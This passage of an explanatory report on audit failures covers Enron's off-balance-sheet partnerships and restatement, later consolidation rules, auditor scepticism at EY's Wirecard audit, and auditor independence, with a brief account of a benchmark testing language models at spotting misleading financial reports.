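Nobody outside Enron wanted to invest. Chewco ended up with a $240 million loan from Barclays Bank, which Enron guaranteed, a $132 million advance from JEDI, and about $11.5 million described as equity, almost exactly 3 percent of the total. Kopper and his associate William Dodson supplied only $125,000 of the equity, and the remaining $11.4 million also came from Barclays. The documents for Barclays' share used the terms "certificates" and "yield" so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues note that this was not unusual at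 the time.

Barclays then asked for security. On 30 December 1997 an Enron officer and Kopper signed a letter agreement that let Chewco use money from JEDI to place $6.6 million in reserve accounts pledged to the bank. Even if the Barclays money counted as equity, at most $4.9 million of it was now at risk, about 1.3 percent of Chewco's capital. Chewco therefore failed the 3 percent test, and JEDI lost its exemption as a result. At the end of 1997, the two together had $711 million of debt that belonged on Enron's balance sheet. It is less clear whether Chewco also failed the control test, since Kopper ran it but may have been too junior for his control to count as Enron's.

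JEDI also increased Enron's reported profits. It held 12 million Enron shares, and when their price rose, Enron recorded part of the gain as income, although a company may not normally count a rise in its own shares as profit. Enron booked $126 million this way in the first quarter of 2000. When the shares fell a year later, Enron left out its part of the loss, about $90 million. Enron's accountants said they had discussed this with Andersen.

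The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Was Warned of Violations, Auditor Says* reports Berardino's testimony that Enron told Andersen about the bank's $11.4 million but not about the cash securing more than half of it. According to CFO, he said Andersen would have required consolidation had it known, which Enron disputed. Andersen's working papers show that it knew JEDI had paid Chewco $16.6 million, the source of that $6.6 million in cash, and had traced the payments in JEDI's records. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether Andersen followed the money one step further, to the reserve accounts.

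When Enron bought Chewco out in March 2001, the contract described a $5.7 million payment as "breakage costs". There is some evidence that Enron chose the phrase because it was less likely to attract Andersen's attention. Kopper and Dodson received more than $10 million on their investment of $125,000.

### The LJM partnerships

Fastow set up two more partnerships in 1999, this time with the board's approval, and ran both. One, LJM1, had $1 million from Fastow and $15 million from two investors linked to the banks Credit Suisse First Boston and NatWest. The other, LJM2, had about 50 investors, who promised $394 million in all. Andersen knew about the partnerships, and Enron mentioned them in its public filings, but so obscurely that readers could not tell what the deals did or how much Fastow earned.

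Enron did more than 20 deals with the partnerships. In some, it sold them assets that it wanted off its books. Near the end of the third and fourth quarters of 1999, it sold them stakes in seven assets, then bought back five, some within three months. The partnerships made a profit on all seven, even when the asset seemed to have lost value.

Buying back an asset is not improper in itself, but Powers and colleagues found some evidence that Enron had promised in advance to protect the partnerships from losses. In trial testimony published by Famous Trials, a witness recalled Fastow saying that LJM would not lose money on a package of poor-quality debt that nobody else would buy and that staff called "nuclear waste". A buyer protected from losses is in effect a lender, so Enron should have kept the asset on its balance sheet and recorded the buyer's money as a debt. The promise was not in the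 sale contract, so an auditor who read only that contract would have found what looked like a genuine sale.

In other deals, the partnerships supposedly insured Enron's investments. Enron had paid $10 million for shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider, and by May 1999 they were worth about $300 million. Enron used mark-to-market accounting for such investments, so it revalued them at the current price every quarter and recorded the change as profit or loss. It had therefore already reported a large gain on shares that it could not sell until the end of the year, and it would have to report a loss if the price fell.

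A company can normally hedge this risk by paying a financially sound outsider to bear any loss. For Rhythms, a hedge of that size would have been extremely expensive or impossible to buy. LJM1 instead created an entity called Swap Sub, which promised to buy the Rhythms shares from Enron at $56 each in 2004. Swap Sub would have to pay mainly with Enron shares that Enron had provided, so the promise would be worth little if the share prices of Rhythms and Enron both fell.

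Swap Sub also failed the 3 percent test from its first day. It had $3.75 million in cash and Enron shares worth about $80 million, after a discount because it could not sell them for four years. Its promise to Enron was a liability of about $104 million, so it owed roughly $20 million more than it had. At the full market price, the shares would have been worth about $130 million, giving Swap Sub about $30 million of equity. Some of Andersen's calculations used the undiscounted price, which may explain its mistake. Both prices were available to Andersen, so the mistake did not require anyone to conceal information from it.

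Powers and colleagues found no clear answer in the accounting rules on whether Enron should also have consolidated LJM1 and LJM2. Fastow managed both, but the investors had some say over their investments, and LJM2's investors could remove him by a large majority vote.

### The Raptors

In 2000, Enron and LJM2 set up four special-purpose entities, the Raptors, which extended the Rhythms idea to a large group of Enron's investments. LJM2 put $30 million into each and was supposed to be the independent owner. In three of them, almost all the other assets were Enron shares or contracts to receive them.

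Suppose a Raptor holds $100 million of Enron shares and agrees to cover any fall in the value of Enron's stake in a broadband company. The stake falls by $60 million. The Raptor then owes Enron $60 million, and Enron records this claim as a gain, which offsets the loss in its reported profit. But the Raptor can pay only with shares that came from Enron, so Enron's shareholders still bear the loss. If the Raptor's Enron shares fall to $50 million, the Raptor is $10 million short, and Enron has to report at least that much of the loss.

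The first Raptor, Talon, received Enron shares and share contracts with a market value of $537 million. Enron recorded them at about 35 percent less, on the grounds that Talon could not sell or hedge them for three years. Enron then counted them at full market value when judging whether Talon could pay its debts. This added $187 million to Talon's apparent capacity to absorb losses, although nobody had put in any more money.

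LJM2's investment was hardly at risk. Under an understanding not recorded in Talon's papers, hedging could begin only after LJM2 had received $41 million or a 30 percent annual return, whichever was greater. Enron supplied the money by paying Talon $41 million for an option that would pay off if Enron's shares fell. LJM2 then had its $30 million back and $11 million more, but on paper the $30 million was still invested. Fastow wrote to LJM2's investors in April 2001 that their return did not depend on the hedges. On any ordinary reading of "at risk", Talon no longer met the equity condition.

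LJM2 also had little reason to object to terms that hurt Talon. Enron and Fastow dated Talon's hedges 3 August 2000, though they didn't finalize many of them until mid-September. Shares in Avici Systems, one of the hedged investments, reached their highest price ever, $162.50, on 3 August and had fallen to about $95 by mid-September. The earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses that had already happened, which no independent insurer would have agreed to cover.

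The third Raptor was weaker still. It was supposed to protect Enron against a fall in the price of The New Power Company's shares, but its main asset was those same shares. They closed at $27 on their first day of trading in October 2000 and were below $10 by mid-November. The fall increased what the Raptor owed Enron and reduced the value of the assets it had to pay with.

By the end of 2000, Enron's claims on the Raptors had reached about $500 million, and two of the four could not pay. Enron first had the stronger Raptors guarantee the weaker ones for 45 days. In March 2001 it gave them more contracts for its own shares, which reduced the loss it reported that quarter from $504 million to $36.6 million. From the third quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2001, Enron reported pre-tax profits of about $1.5 billion, before the cost of closing the Raptors. Without the Raptors, it would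 have reported $429 million.

Andersen advised on the Raptors from their design to their closure. Powers and colleagues concluded that Andersen's accountants were in a position to understand every critical feature of the Raptors. With Chewco, by contrast, the auditor lacked one decisive document.

### The corrections of October and November 2001

On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a $544 million after-tax charge, mostly from closing the Raptors, and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity, the part of the company's value left for its owners. One billion dollars of the reduction corrected an elementary error. Enron had given the Raptors shares and share contracts in return for IOUs, and had counted the IOUs as assets that increased its equity. A company that issues shares for a promise of payment has not yet been paid, so it should deduct the promise from equity.

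On 8 November, Enron announced in its *Form 8-K* (2001), a filing with the SEC, that investors should no longer rely on its accounts since 1997. Chewco, JEDI and Swap Sub should all have been consolidated.

| $ million | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net income first reported | 105 | 703 | 893 | 979 |
| Effect of Chewco and JEDI | −45 | −107 | −153 | −91 |
| Effect of Swap Sub | 0 | 0 | −95 | −8 |
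| Other corrections | −51 | −6 | −2 | −33 |
| Corrected net income | 9 | 590 | 643 | 847 |
| Debt missing at year-end | 711 | 561 | 685 | 628 |

Enron's auditors had proposed the other corrections during earlier audits and then waived them as immaterial. In 1997 these corrections came to $51 million, which was almost half of reported net income and a tenth of net income before unusual items.

The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Reissues Financial Reports* noted that the restatement reduced net income by $586 million, or about 20 percent, with the first three quarters of 2001 included. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron faces Nov. 26 deadline on partnership collateral* also reported a $2.59 billion increase in debt. That figure adds the four year-end amounts in the table, so it counts much of the same borrowing up to four times. The missing debt was at most $711 million at any of these year-ends.

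### Looking for what is not on the list

Auditors cannot find what is missing from a list by sampling from it, however large the sample. A sample of a company's listed debts would look the same whether the list was complete or left out half of them, so a clean result is no evidence that the list is complete.

An auditor can find a missing item through a listed one. For example, an interest payment in the bank records may belong to a loan that is not in the accounts, but the auditor finds the loan only by asking what the payment was for. Most searches for omitted debts start from such traces or from records that someone else keeps.

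**Later payments.** Checking January's payments against December's accounts works well for finding unrecorded suppliers' bills, but badly for finding long-term loans to an entity that makes its own payments, as Chewco did. The check was better suited to the LJM asset sales, because Enron's payments to buy the assets back would have given auditors reason to ask whether it had really sold them.

**Lenders' records.** A bank can reveal loans its client has left out, as Longtop's banks did, and the auditor can check whether the interest paid fits the debt recorded. Barclays knew about the $6.6 million because it had demanded that money. It also called its $11.4 million a loan while Enron called it equity, so comparing the two sides' papers would have exposed the disagreement. But Barclays' customers in this deal were two shell companies behind Chewco, so an auditor asking Barclays would have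 needed to name them and probably get their consent. Andersen said it had carried out "audit procedures" on Chewco in 1997, but Berardino did not specify which.

**Contracts and minutes.** Auditors read board minutes and major contracts for promises that the accounts omit. The minutes for Chewco mentioned $11 million of equity without naming its source. Enron had the letter agreement on the reserve accounts, and its own staff and lawyers found the documents once they looked in the autumn of 2001. An auditor can demand all agreements connected with a deal, but a client can withhold one, and an oral promise, like the one Fastow allegedly made to LJM, leaves no document to find.

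**Related parties.** A related party is a person or firm whose ties to the company may distort dealings between them, such as a business owned by a director. Auditors ask managers to declare any related parties and check the answers against company registers and unusual transactions. Fastow's role in LJM was known, but Kopper certified in September 2000 that he was complying with Enron's code of conduct while holding interests in Chewco and LJM2 that apparently broke it. A search under Kopper's name could also have missed the Chewco stake he had transferred to Dodson.

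These searches could have helped with Chewco and perhaps with the side promises. They would have helped little with Swap Sub and the Raptors, which Andersen already knew about. An audit for completeness needs both a way to find entities and a correct rule for deciding which belong in the accounts. A declaration of AI chips would also need such a rule, for example to decide whether to include chips that a state controls through a company it does not own.

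### Bad rules or a bad audit

Those who blame the accounting rules can point to the $27 billion that Enron kept in affiliates. The restatement brought in only a small fraction of this, three entities and $628 million of debt at the end of 2000. At the 2001 hearing, Congressman Mascara, who held an accounting licence, said it was outrageous if a company could leave an entity's debts off its balance sheet because an outsider had put in 3 percent. Herdman told another member that leaving such debts out was not always untruthful. He said the SEC would urge the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, to finish its criteria for when a company must include them.

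But Chewco and Swap Sub broke the rules that existed, so bad rules cannot explain why Enron had to restate its accounts for them. Powers and colleagues argued that the Raptors probably broke them too, because LJM2's money was no longer at risk and because Enron was using its own shares to produce income. A competent audit under those rules should have stopped at least Swap Sub and the Raptors.

In Andersen's defense, Berardino told Congress that Chewco accounted for 80 percent of the restatement's effect and that important information about it had been withheld from his staff. He said the other 20 percent came from an honest error in accounting for Swap Sub. The split is right for net income, since the table gives $396 million for Chewco and JEDI and $103 million for Swap Sub. But it leaves out the Raptors, the entities Andersen knew most about, which added almost $1.1 billion to pre-tax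 profits in five quarters.

The two sides also disagreed about Andersen's part in creating the entities. According to Rediff, Powers told Congress that the auditors had been well paid to help design them, and Berardino answered that Andersen knew of the deals but had not helped to establish the partnerships. Both statements could be literally true, because advising on a structure is different from founding a partnership. CNN (2002) quoted Andersen's complaint that the committee's report was meant to protect Enron's leadership and board by shifting the blame. The committee was Enron's own and heard mostly from Enron's people, but it also found that the board had failed in its duty, which makes it less likely that the report was meant to protect the board.

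An Andersen memorandum of December 2000 recorded that the Houston audit team had consulted two partners in Chicago about the 45-day guarantee between the Raptors, and the team accepted the guarantee. According to an amended version dated 12 October 2001, the same partners had advised that Enron could not use the guarantee to avoid recording a loss. If the amended version is accurate, the Houston team did not follow the partners' correct advice.

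The accounting rules probably explain why Enron could move so much off its balance sheet. The false profits of 2000 and 2001 were due more to audit failures, and concealment did much to keep Chewco out of the accounts.

### The rules after Enron

FASB replaced the 3 percent test in January 2003 and revised the new rule that December. Under Interpretation No. 46, accountants first check whether an entity has enough equity to operate without further support, and whether its owners have the usual power and bear the usual risks. Accountants presume that equity below 10 percent is too little unless the company can show otherwise, and even 10 percent or more may not be enough. If the entity fails either test, the company that would bear most of its expected losses has to consolidate it. If no one would bear most of the losses, whoever would receive most of the expected gains has to consolidate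 it.

The outside investor's €0.6 million would no longer be enough on its own to keep the entity off the wholesaler's balance sheet. If the wholesaler guaranteed the entity's loan, it would bear most of the likely losses and would have to consolidate the entity. Enron would very likely have had to consolidate the Raptors for the same reason.

Some banks soon found a way to avoid consolidating entities under the new calculation. They sold outsiders a small security designed to absorb just over half of an entity's *expected* losses, while remaining exposed to the much larger losses of a crisis. Many entities that held packaged mortgages were exempt from the calculation. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, FASB abolished that exemption and, from 2010, replaced the calculation with a two-part test. A company must consolidate an entity if it has the power to direct the activities that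 matter most to the entity's results and could bear losses or receive benefits that are significant to the entity. The international standard, IFRS 10, has used a similar test of power and exposure since 2013.

A judgement about power is harder to get around than a fixed percentage, but accountants can disagree about it, and a client has a strong incentive to dispute it. The judgement also depends on knowing all the terms, and applying even the present rules would not have revealed the reserve accounts at Barclays to Andersen. Since 2014, the PCAOB has required auditors to test whether a company's own list of related parties is complete and, when a significant transaction looks unusual, to read the underlying documents and ask what business purpose it serves.

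## Scepticism: warning signs that did not change the audit opinion

Both firms had warnings in their own files, but Andersen's accountants understood the Raptors and accepted them, and EY's auditors gave a forwarded email more weight than a colleague's findings about PayEasy. Auditors have a duty of professional scepticism, which includes following up signs that evidence may be false. Australian auditing standards, as INTHEBLACK quotes them, describe it as "an attitude that includes a questioning mind", together with being alert to possible misstatement and critically assessing the evidence.

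Scepticism is different from independence. An auditor with no financial tie to a company can still believe its managers too easily, perhaps because they are pleasant and were right last year, while one who depends on the client's fee may notice every problem and keep quiet.

*Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory* (Nolder and Kadous, 2018) defines scepticism partly as a way of thinking critically about evidence and partly as an attitude, which includes the auditor's feelings about risk. Scepticism is also more than suspicion, because an auditor who distrusted everything equally would have no reason to give a bank's reply more weight than a note from the chief financial officer.

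### How far to trust management at the start

An auditor who takes a neutral stance makes no assumption about whether managers are honest. Under presumptive doubt, the auditor assumes some carelessness, incompetence or dishonesty until the evidence indicates otherwise. If the medical-equipment wholesaler's sales jump by 30 percent in December, a neutral auditor asks why and checks the answer against invoices and delivery notes. A doubting auditor starts from the possibility that someone inflated the sales and looks for evidence of it, such as many pumps being returned in January.

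The main argument for neutrality is that it keeps audit costs down. Glover and Prawitt (2013), in *Enhancing Auditor Professional Skepticism*, argue that most items in an audit carry modest risk, and that doubting all of them would produce more evidence than necessary. They propose a sliding scale, with neutrality for most items, presumptive doubt where the risk is high, and a forensic investigation once tests reveal fraud. Auditing standards are already neutral in their general wording, but they require auditors to presume a risk of fraud in revenue at every company, however honest its managers have seemed. The six largest audit networks commissioned the paper, and they would have to do any extra work that a stricter stance required.

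Britain's Auditing Practices Board doubted that a neutral mindset was ever appropriate for auditors. According to a paper from the FRC, the British audit regulator, auditors already apply their mindset when they assess risk, and that assessment determines how much evidence they gather. This is a problem for the sliding scale, because an auditor who starts out too trusting will rate the risk as low and may never collect the evidence that would correct the rating.

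Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, compared neutrality and presumptive doubt in an experiment with 96 auditors from one of the Big Four firms in the Netherlands. They measured each stance with a questionnaire, and the one for presumptive doubt scored how little a person trusted others. This distrust score predicted sceptical judgements better than the neutrality score did, especially when the client's controls were weak. But the experiment doesn't show that more sceptical auditors would find more fraud per hour of work.

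### Project Ring

EY received an unusually good tip at the start of its audit of Wirecard's 2016 accounts. Wirecard had bought a group of Indian companies, called Hermes in EY's files, from a fund named Fund 1A. Part of the price was a €110 million earn-out, a payment that depended on the companies' later results. In early summer 2016, a partner at EY India who had spoken with Hermes's chief financial officer passed on allegations that senior Wirecard managers had a stake in the fund and would share in the earn-out, and that Hermes was inventing revenue to reach its targets, on instructions from Stephan von Erffa, Wirecard's head of accounting. The chief financial officer had also asked what "personal compensation" the partner would want for approving the revenue. A second EY India partner backed the account, and Rödl & Partner considered both partners credible.

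EY's German team took the matter to Wirecard's supervisory board, the body that oversees management. At a meeting on 8 September, chief financial officer Burkhard Ley offered to disclose his personal finances. Four days later he withdrew the offer, would not agree to interviews and complained that EY had gone straight to the supervisory board. That same day, the management board hired EY's forensic staff to investigate, under the name Project Ring, so the people under suspicion were also the client and had to supply the documents. The forensic staff were to test Hermes's revenue, review the emails of at least one Wirecard employee and, optionally, look into executives' finances.

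Months later, in February 2017, Wirecard still had not produced reliable transaction data, and EY proposed a quicker method. On 16 March EY told Ley that Hermes's revenue for 2015 and 2016 lacked adequate support, and that this might lead to a qualified opinion (one with a stated reservation). On 29 March it gave the supervisory board the same warning in writing, with more than 20 open questions. Ley replied the next day that additional questions were not feasible at the moment. The chief executive, Markus Braun, blamed the allegations mainly on personal dislike between two people in India.

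On 4 April, a day before the planned opinion, the forensic staff reported how far they had got.

| Allegation | Forensic findings on 4 April 2017 | What the auditors relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes invented revenue to raise the earn-out | Signs that someone had deliberately raised profits, without a clear explanation | Mainly discussions with the management board |
| Wirecard managers had a stake in the seller | Pending, with no interviews or email review | Written declarations by the managers |
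| Hermes's accountants followed orders from Germany | Pending, with no interviews or email review | Statements by the management board |
| Hermes's finance chief offered a bribe | Pending, with no interviews or email review | The board's account of a personal dispute, and the finance chief's dismissal |

Von Erffa was among those who signed the declarations. The forensic investigation found, among other things, that Hermes had counted interest and tax items in its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), which raised the earn-out by an estimated €13.6 million. EY accepted this treatment, partly because Indian accounting rules did not define EBITDA. EY also made its own estimate of revenue, which differed from the recorded figure by 46 percent, and filed it as supporting evidence. It left its overall risk rating at "moderate".

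EY gave the group accounts an unqualified opinion on 5 April 2017. At a meeting that day, it told the supervisory board that management had failed to address matters that could, in some circumstances, threaten the company's survival. According to a handwritten note, the chairman said he was pleased about the unqualified opinion.

The forensic staff kept trying for another year. Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, had wanted to stop the project in autumn 2017, and management ended it in 2018 before the interviews were done. In their last letter, in April 2018, the investigators wrote that they had found transactions and connections that might support the allegations but neither confirmed nor refuted them. The audit team recorded no findings that affected the accounts.

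This audit can be criticised on what EY knew at the time. EY was sceptical for most of the audit, took its concerns above the executives and wrote down what it needed for an unqualified opinion. It then gave that opinion after receiving mostly assurances from the people under suspicion.

### The warning signs without hindsight

Hindsight matters more for the partner business, which EY never investigated as intensively as Hermes. Rödl & Partner found that seven of the typical fraud indicators listed in the German auditing standard fitted this business, but conceded that it is difficult to set aside what everyone learned later. In its own fraud analysis, EY had identified inflated revenue as a risk, but it did not work through the standard's list. It also left out the risk that managers might override controls, which the standard requires auditors to assume in every audit.

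A fair test is whether EY had the information at the time and how often an honest company would look the same.

**Wirecard's fast-growing sales brought in little cash.** This was a strong warning sign even at the time. EY's working papers contained both the partners' revenue and their small payments, so EY could have compared them by simple division. An honest, growing company could leave its commissions with partners as security for a while. But Wirecard had to finance the growing deposits with loans and shareholders' money, and an honest management would probably have pressed for better terms.

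**Higher margins for less work.** Wirecard earned a much higher gross margin on payments processed by partners than on those processed by its own bank, and the gap was growing as the first margin rose and the second fell. Wirecard's explanation was that risky merchants paid more, yet it had never had to cover a loss, and its 2014 risk report put the risk on the partners' debts at only €41,500. Rödl & Partner saw a contradiction between the high fees and the low risk, but it may not be one, since a pornography site that few banks will serve might pay high fees even if it never defaults. Without hindsight, the margins were little more than a reason to ask the merchants what they paid.

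**Executives who supplied the evidence.** Marsalek, von Erffa and Oliver Bellenhaus, the head of the Dubai subsidiary, provided documents and performed simple checks that a company of this size would normally leave to its control departments. They might have done so innocently, because few others knew about a sensitive business, but that would not make the documents stronger evidence. In its planning slides for the 2016 audit, EY told staff that management's statements carried less weight than outside evidence and needed further support.

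Rödl & Partner also listed critical press coverage, the indicator that looks most convincing in hindsight because readers now know the journalists were right. EY attributed the articles to a poor understanding of Wirecard's business, and journalists do sometimes misunderstand honest companies. The other indicators were poor bookkeeping, security that made little economic sense, and doubts about management's integrity. EY's research had also found unusually close ties between Wirecard and its partner Senjo. Two people had sold E-Creditplus to Wirecard for about €12.8 million in 2009, later bought it back for €0.1 million, and then turned up at Senjo.

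Several weak signs can add up to a strong one. Suppose that one company in 200 is a major fraud, and that a warning sign appears at 60 percent of frauds and 10 percent of honest companies. A company with that sign has only a 3 percent chance of being a fraud, so an auditor who dismisses it will usually be right. Three such signs, if independent, raise the chance to about 52 percent. Wirecard's signs were not fully independent, because one odd business model could produce several of them, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, EY's files show no attempt to consider the signs together.

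### Why auditors hold back

An auditor who follows up a warning sign usually finds nothing. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, a study of American-style performance reviews in auditing, cites research on 160 sampling tests from 51 audits. Nearly 60 percent of the tests found no misstatement, and in 90 percent the error was at most half a percent of the balance. The auditor can still exceed the budget, strain relations with the client and delay other work, as the accounting professor Joseph Brazel says in NC State's *Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors* (2021).

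Supervisors tend to make this worse through the outcome effect, which means judging a decision by its outcome and ignoring what the person knew at the time. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, repeated a 2016 experiment in which evaluators rated staff who had investigated a problem for good reason. The evaluators rewarded staff who found a misstatement and marked down those who did not. The researchers tried to reduce the effect and failed. In related experiments, it persisted even when the auditor had a superior's approval before doing the extra work.

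*Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* found that rewarding auditors for asking good questions can backfire. The researchers asked 112 audit seniors from an international firm to imagine that they had checked a client's depreciation figures. The checks had been justified, but had found no error, annoyed the client and gone over budget. Half the auditors then read that their manager had rated the work "exceeded expectations", and the other half read "met expectations". All of them then analysed the client's sales, which had grown by 9 percent while measures such as customer and employee numbers had fallen by 1, 21 or 41 percent.

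Among auditors without the better rating, 35 percent wanted more work on sales when the contradiction was mild and 70 percent when it was severe. Auditors with the better rating barely reacted to its severity, and only 44 percent wanted more work in the severe case. They recognised the contradiction but were less willing to act on it or tell their manager. The researchers suggest that these auditors saw the good rating as a lucky result that was unlikely to recur, and decided not to risk what they had gained.

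Each group had only about 18 people, so the gap between 70 and 44 percent is about five auditors. The researchers had also predicted that severe contradictions would weaken the harmful effect, but found the opposite. The result is therefore weak evidence against rewards in general. Auditors whose real supervisors had regularly rewarded such work were more motivated to be sceptical. In a separate survey of 127 supervisors, those who expected their own bosses to approve rated justified but fruitless checks more highly.

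Outside pressure can also encourage scepticism, depending on what it rewards. In a survey described in IFAC's *Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, auditors reported that inspections and reviews of their working papers made them more sceptical, while tight time budgets and excessive documentation made them less so. The outcome effect would have led reviewers to rate Project Ring poorly, because it took 19 months and proved nothing either way.

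### Language models as sceptics

Automated checks might avoid some of these incentives because, unlike an auditor, a program does not risk a bad performance review for raising a false alarm. In *AuditFraudBench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could recognise misleading accounts. They took 84 cases in which the SEC had punished accounting misconduct and matched them with the companies' original reports and, where available, the corrected ones.

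In the first task, the models judged whether management had correctly explained a change in results. All eight scored at least 97 percent, but every explanation in the set was wrong, so always answering "misleading" would have scored 100 percent. The models were much worse at describing the real cause.

In the second task, the models received 294 misleading passages from company reports. GPT-5.5 flagged 12, and the best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with reasoning, flagged 72. In the third task, the models sorted descriptions of known misconduct into five types. GPT-5.5 was right 52 percent of the time, compared with the 37 percent it would have scored by always choosing the most common type.

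The models scored low on the second task partly because the passages gave them little evidence. One passage said that the Tribune Company's revenue had grown by 2 percent. The fraud was that two of the company's newspapers had inflated their circulation, which the passage did not mention, so even an expert could not have detected it from the passage. Other mistakes suggest that the models were too trusting. GPT-5.5 passed a misleading report from MQ Associates partly because the company admitted that it had grown more slowly than its market, which the model treated as a sign of balanced reporting.

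A developer could make a model more suspicious by changing its instructions, which would move it from neutrality towards presumptive doubt. AuditFraudBench cannot show whether that would be an improvement, because its first two tasks contain no honest passages and so cannot measure false alarms. Newer models may do better than those Liu and colleagues tested. But better detection would have solved only part of the problem at Wirecard, where EY's forensic staff had already raised the alarm and the audit team explained it away.

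### When the evidence stays inconclusive

Auditors do not have to prove fraud before withholding an unqualified opinion. If a flood closes one of the wholesaler's warehouses and the auditor cannot verify €5 million of stock, the auditor can issue a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of that item. If the auditor can verify neither the €40 million of stock nor the €30 million owed by customers, the doubt affects most of the balance sheet, and the auditor should refuse to give an opinion, which is called a disclaimer. An adverse opinion, which states that the accounts as a whole are wrong, requires evidence that they are.

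EY could have qualified its opinion on the 2016 accounts over the Indian revenue, as it had threatened to do. A disclaimer would have been more suitable if EY had concluded that it lacked evidence for the far larger partner business. EY did refuse to sign in June 2020.

These options harm the client, which makes the threat of using them powerful. After a qualified opinion, banks may demand early repayment and shareholders may sell, even if the company later turns out to be honest. EY could also have postponed its opinion, but Wirecard had scheduled its results press conference for 6 April 2017. By delivering evidence late, Wirecard's executives could force EY to either accept weak answers or cause a public scandal within days. Rödl & Partner noted that a deadline must not lower the standard of evidence, and that late delivery can itself be a sign of fraud.

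Inspectors of AI chips would face a similar choice if they could only declare a state compliant or accuse it of cheating. The equivalent of a qualified opinion would be a report that they had verified, say, 80 percent of the declared chips and could not check the rest.

An auditor can also resign, as Deloitte did at Longtop, and investors learn more from a resignation letter as detailed as Deloitte's than from a silent departure. Resigning is harder in Germany, where an auditor may do so only for an important reason, and a disagreement with the client over qualifying or refusing the opinion does not count as one. EY therefore could not have resigned from Wirecard in 2017 just to avoid such a disagreement.

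## Independence: who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who qualifies an opinion or resigns may lose the client and the fees it pays. Auditing rules therefore require auditor independence, meaning freedom from ties, above all financial ones, that would bias the auditor's judgement. An auditor is independent in fact if no such tie influences the audit, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect that one does. An auditor who owns shares in the medical-equipment wholesaler but would still report every missing pump is independent in fact but not in appearance. The rules ban the shareholding anyway, because a bank reading the audit opinion cannot tell this auditor from one who would keep quiet.

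### From the fee to the finding

Critics of the present system argue that inspectors will be lenient toward a party that selects them, pays them and can dismiss them. Each step of this argument depends on conditions that do not always hold.

Letting a company choose its auditor leads to lenient audits only if the people choosing want a lenient auditor and know where to find one. F. Donald Coster wanted one at McKesson & Robbins and appointed the auditor himself. At listed American companies, independent directors choose the auditor, and they have less reason to want a lenient one because they may be sued if managers steal.

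When payment biases an auditor, the bias comes from fees the auditor still hopes to earn, either from next year's audit or from consulting. A fee need not cause bias if it is fixed in advance and is the same whatever the auditor finds.

Dismissing an auditor can also cause problems for the client. A German company cannot simply dismiss its auditor during an audit, because a court has to appoint the replacement. A listed American company must announce a change of auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the old one, which may alarm investors. But a company in either country can wait a few months and choose another auditor for the following year.

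Finally, an auditor will choose leniency only if it expects leniency to cost less than honesty. Suppose the wholesaler's auditor earns €50,000 a year in profit from the audit and expects to keep it for ten years, so €500,000 is at stake. If being caught approving false accounts would cost the firm €20 million in damages and lost clients, leniency pays only if the chance of discovery is below 2.5 percent.

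Auditors may not calculate like this at all. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, heavier penalties will help less than the arithmetic implies, because auditors will not notice that they are being lenient.

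### Andersen's largest worries about a large client

Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) put Andersen's fees for advising on the partnerships' accounting at $5.7 million. Andersen's auditors were therefore checking accounting that their own firm had been paid to advise on, and objecting would have meant criticizing their colleagues or themselves.

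In February 2001, Andersen executives met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to Fox News (2015), the Andersen accountant Michael Jones wrote in an email that they had discussed the conflicts of interest of Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, and how much he earned from his partnership. They also discussed how much the partnership's deals contributed to Enron's profits, and described some of Enron's earnings as "intelligent gambling", as CNN Money (2002) reported. They estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, judged the risks manageable and kept the client.

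Andersen called the memo a standard annual review, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*. That is believable, and reviewing risky clients every year is sensible. But Powers and colleagues found that the auditors had not told the board's audit committee about weaknesses in Enron's controls, and that omission is harder to excuse.

Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, also denied that the money had mattered. In an interview quoted by CFO, he said that Andersen was a $10 billion organisation and that Enron was "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees". His figure is right for 2000, when Enron's $52 million came to about half a percent. But David Duncan, the lead partner in Houston, was mainly responsible for the audit decisions, and losing Enron would have hurt his career far more than the firm. A firm's size protects its judgement only if someone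 with no stake in the client can overrule the lead partner.

Andersen had a group of experts who advised audit teams on difficult accounting questions. Carl Bass, a partner in that group, repeatedly objected to Enron's accounting. Enron's managers complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron could therefore get a critic removed without dismissing its auditor. This is stronger evidence of Enron's influence over Andersen than the fees, which establish only that Andersen had a motive to please Enron.

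Even so, Enron is a single case, and Andersen's accountants may have been mistaken as well as compromised. In July 2002, the Congressional Research Service (2002) still treated the effect of consulting on Andersen's independence as an open question. Nobody can rerun the audit to see whether a firm with no fees from Enron to lose would have reached a different result.

### The shredding and the overturned conviction

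On 12 October 2001, an Andersen lawyer emailed the firm's Enron team a reminder of its policy on keeping and destroying documents. A week later, Enron told the team that the SEC had opened an inquiry. On 23 October, Duncan told his staff to follow the policy, and they shredded papers and deleted files until 9 November, the day after the SEC's subpoena arrived. Andersen dismissed Duncan in January 2002, and Enron then dismissed Andersen, citing the destroyed documents, as CFO magazine reported.

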